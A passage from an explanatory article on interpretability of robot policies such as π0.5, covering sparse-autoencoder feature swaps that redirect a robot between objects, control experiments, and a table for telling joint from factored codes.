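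They found the features using the instruction "pick up the [noun]" and applied them to "pick up the [noun] and put it in the basket", with the objects and basket in random positions. An average of 2.5 SAE features made the robot reach for the other object in 88 percent of 60 trials and put it in the basket in 75 percent. With block features, the rates were 100 and 93 percent. The SAE features did worst at redirecting the robot from the towel to the mouse, where it completed the redirected task in four of ten trials.

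This is strong evidence that a few features can select an object in a longer task and in new layouts. But both tasks begin by picking up the object, so a feature for "pick up banana" would work as well as one for "banana". The researchers made the swap in layer 3, at the noun's position, where it closely resembles changing the word.

The same paper tested later layers, but only on the first predicted movements. At the image patches in layer 7, about 36 SAE features reproduced 97 percent of the effect of replacing the full activations. In layer 23, near the output, one feature reproduced 98 percent, even for pairs of objects the researchers hadn't used to choose it. A feature that works for any pair probably represents a target position, so successfully redirecting the policy at that layer wouldn't show that it has a separate part for each object.

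A swap can also fail because it creates an activation that the network would never produce. Grant and colleagues checked for this when they inserted whole activations into layer 16 of π0.5's action expert. They used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average relative to the normal spread. The distance averaged 46.9 for inserted activations and 18.0 for normal ones. Swapping a few features should usually move an activation less, but the team needs to measure the distance before treating a failed swap as evidence of a joint code.

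### What each control excludes

Intervening on random directions of equal length shows how much of an effect comes from general damage. Random directions are also a check on how features are named. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues applied MIND's naming rule to concepts that hold at every action token of π0.5, such as an open hand. In one task, 3,231 random directions received names, covering 21 concepts, while 61 SAE features received names covering 22. One direction in the action expert accounted for 34 percent of the variance and was enough to tell whether the hand was open, so many random directions picked up some of the same signal. No random direction received a name for the concepts they read at a single token.

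**Rotated features** test whether another way of dividing the same space would work as well. The team has to mix object features with action features, because if it mixed only object features with one another while preserving their sum, the swap would change the activation exactly as before.

**An untrained network** shows how much of the separation was already in the input. It can't perform the tasks, so the team uses it only for naming and decoding. The team needs this control because SAEs can also find nameable features in random networks. In the invented experiment, the untrained policy yields one name that still applies in the held-out combinations, and its decoder ranks 56 percent of pairs correctly.

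**Linear probes** can find parts the dictionary missed. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues' probes found every concept they tested, but at the last instruction token, the SAE features covered only 14 concepts in one task and 6 in the other. The team also uses probes to find a subspace for objects, then swaps that subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) likewise matches each variable to its own subspace of a language model and measures interchange intervention accuracy. The team must find the subspace using only trained combinations, or it could fit the subspace to the result it wants to test.

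**A dictionary fitted to shuffled episodes** shows how many names the search could produce by chance. The team shuffles each coordinate of the activations separately across episodes, which keeps each coordinate's range of values but removes the patterns across coordinates. They then fit an SAE to the shuffled vectors and try to name its features on the real activations. If this produced as many names as the original features did, the names wouldn't depend on anything the original SAE had learned about those patterns. In a related control, Ahmed and colleagues shuffled the concept labels and found no names.

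### Which steps researchers have taken

Published agent studies have taken many of these steps separately. Swann and colleagues fitted one dictionary per layer to 40 tasks and compared seven seeds. Ahmed and colleagues tested fixed names and steering on a task that was not used to fit the dictionary. Grant and colleagues swapped whole activations between tasks and moved the object afterwards. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* swapped object features.

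Robot policies may also be able to combine tasks. Grant and colleagues cite a study of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in which blending the activations for two instructions made the robot chain the two behaviours into a new task. But the same study found that π0 linked object names to where those objects stood in the demonstrations. Grant and colleagues also built a direction from 32 SAE features in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone. When the robot had no instruction, this direction made it complete the chosen task in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 74 for the direction they had computed from the full activations.

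None of these studies crossed actions with objects, held some combinations out of the training data for both the policy's fine-tuning and the dictionary, and then swapped features between tasks that differed in both action and object. Doing all three would distinguish a feature for an object from a feature for an action on that object.

### Reading the results together

The conclusions in the table hold only if the robot can perform the held-out combinations when asked and the controls don't produce the same results. Each conclusion applies only to the layer tested, since a policy could keep its parts separate in one layer and combine them in a later one. A real policy may also fall between two rows, or fit one row for objects and another for actions. The invented robot mostly fits the last row.

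| SAE feature names | Decoder on the activations | Swap of SAE features | Swap of the probe subspace | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most features fire in one combination only | Near chance for new actions | Robot performs the source task, or only general damage | No old action on the new object | Joint code |
| Names apply in several trained tasks but fail in new combinations | Much worse for new combinations | Works only if it leads to a trained combination | Works only if it leads to a trained combination | Shared but not transferable features |
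| Names fail in new combinations | Works for new combinations | Fails | Old action on the new object | Factored code missed by the dictionary |
| Names apply in new combinations | Works for new combinations | No specific effect | No specific effect | Separate information, but no evidence that the policy uses it |
| Names apply in new combinations | Works for new combinations | Old action on the new object | Old action on the new object | Factored code in use |
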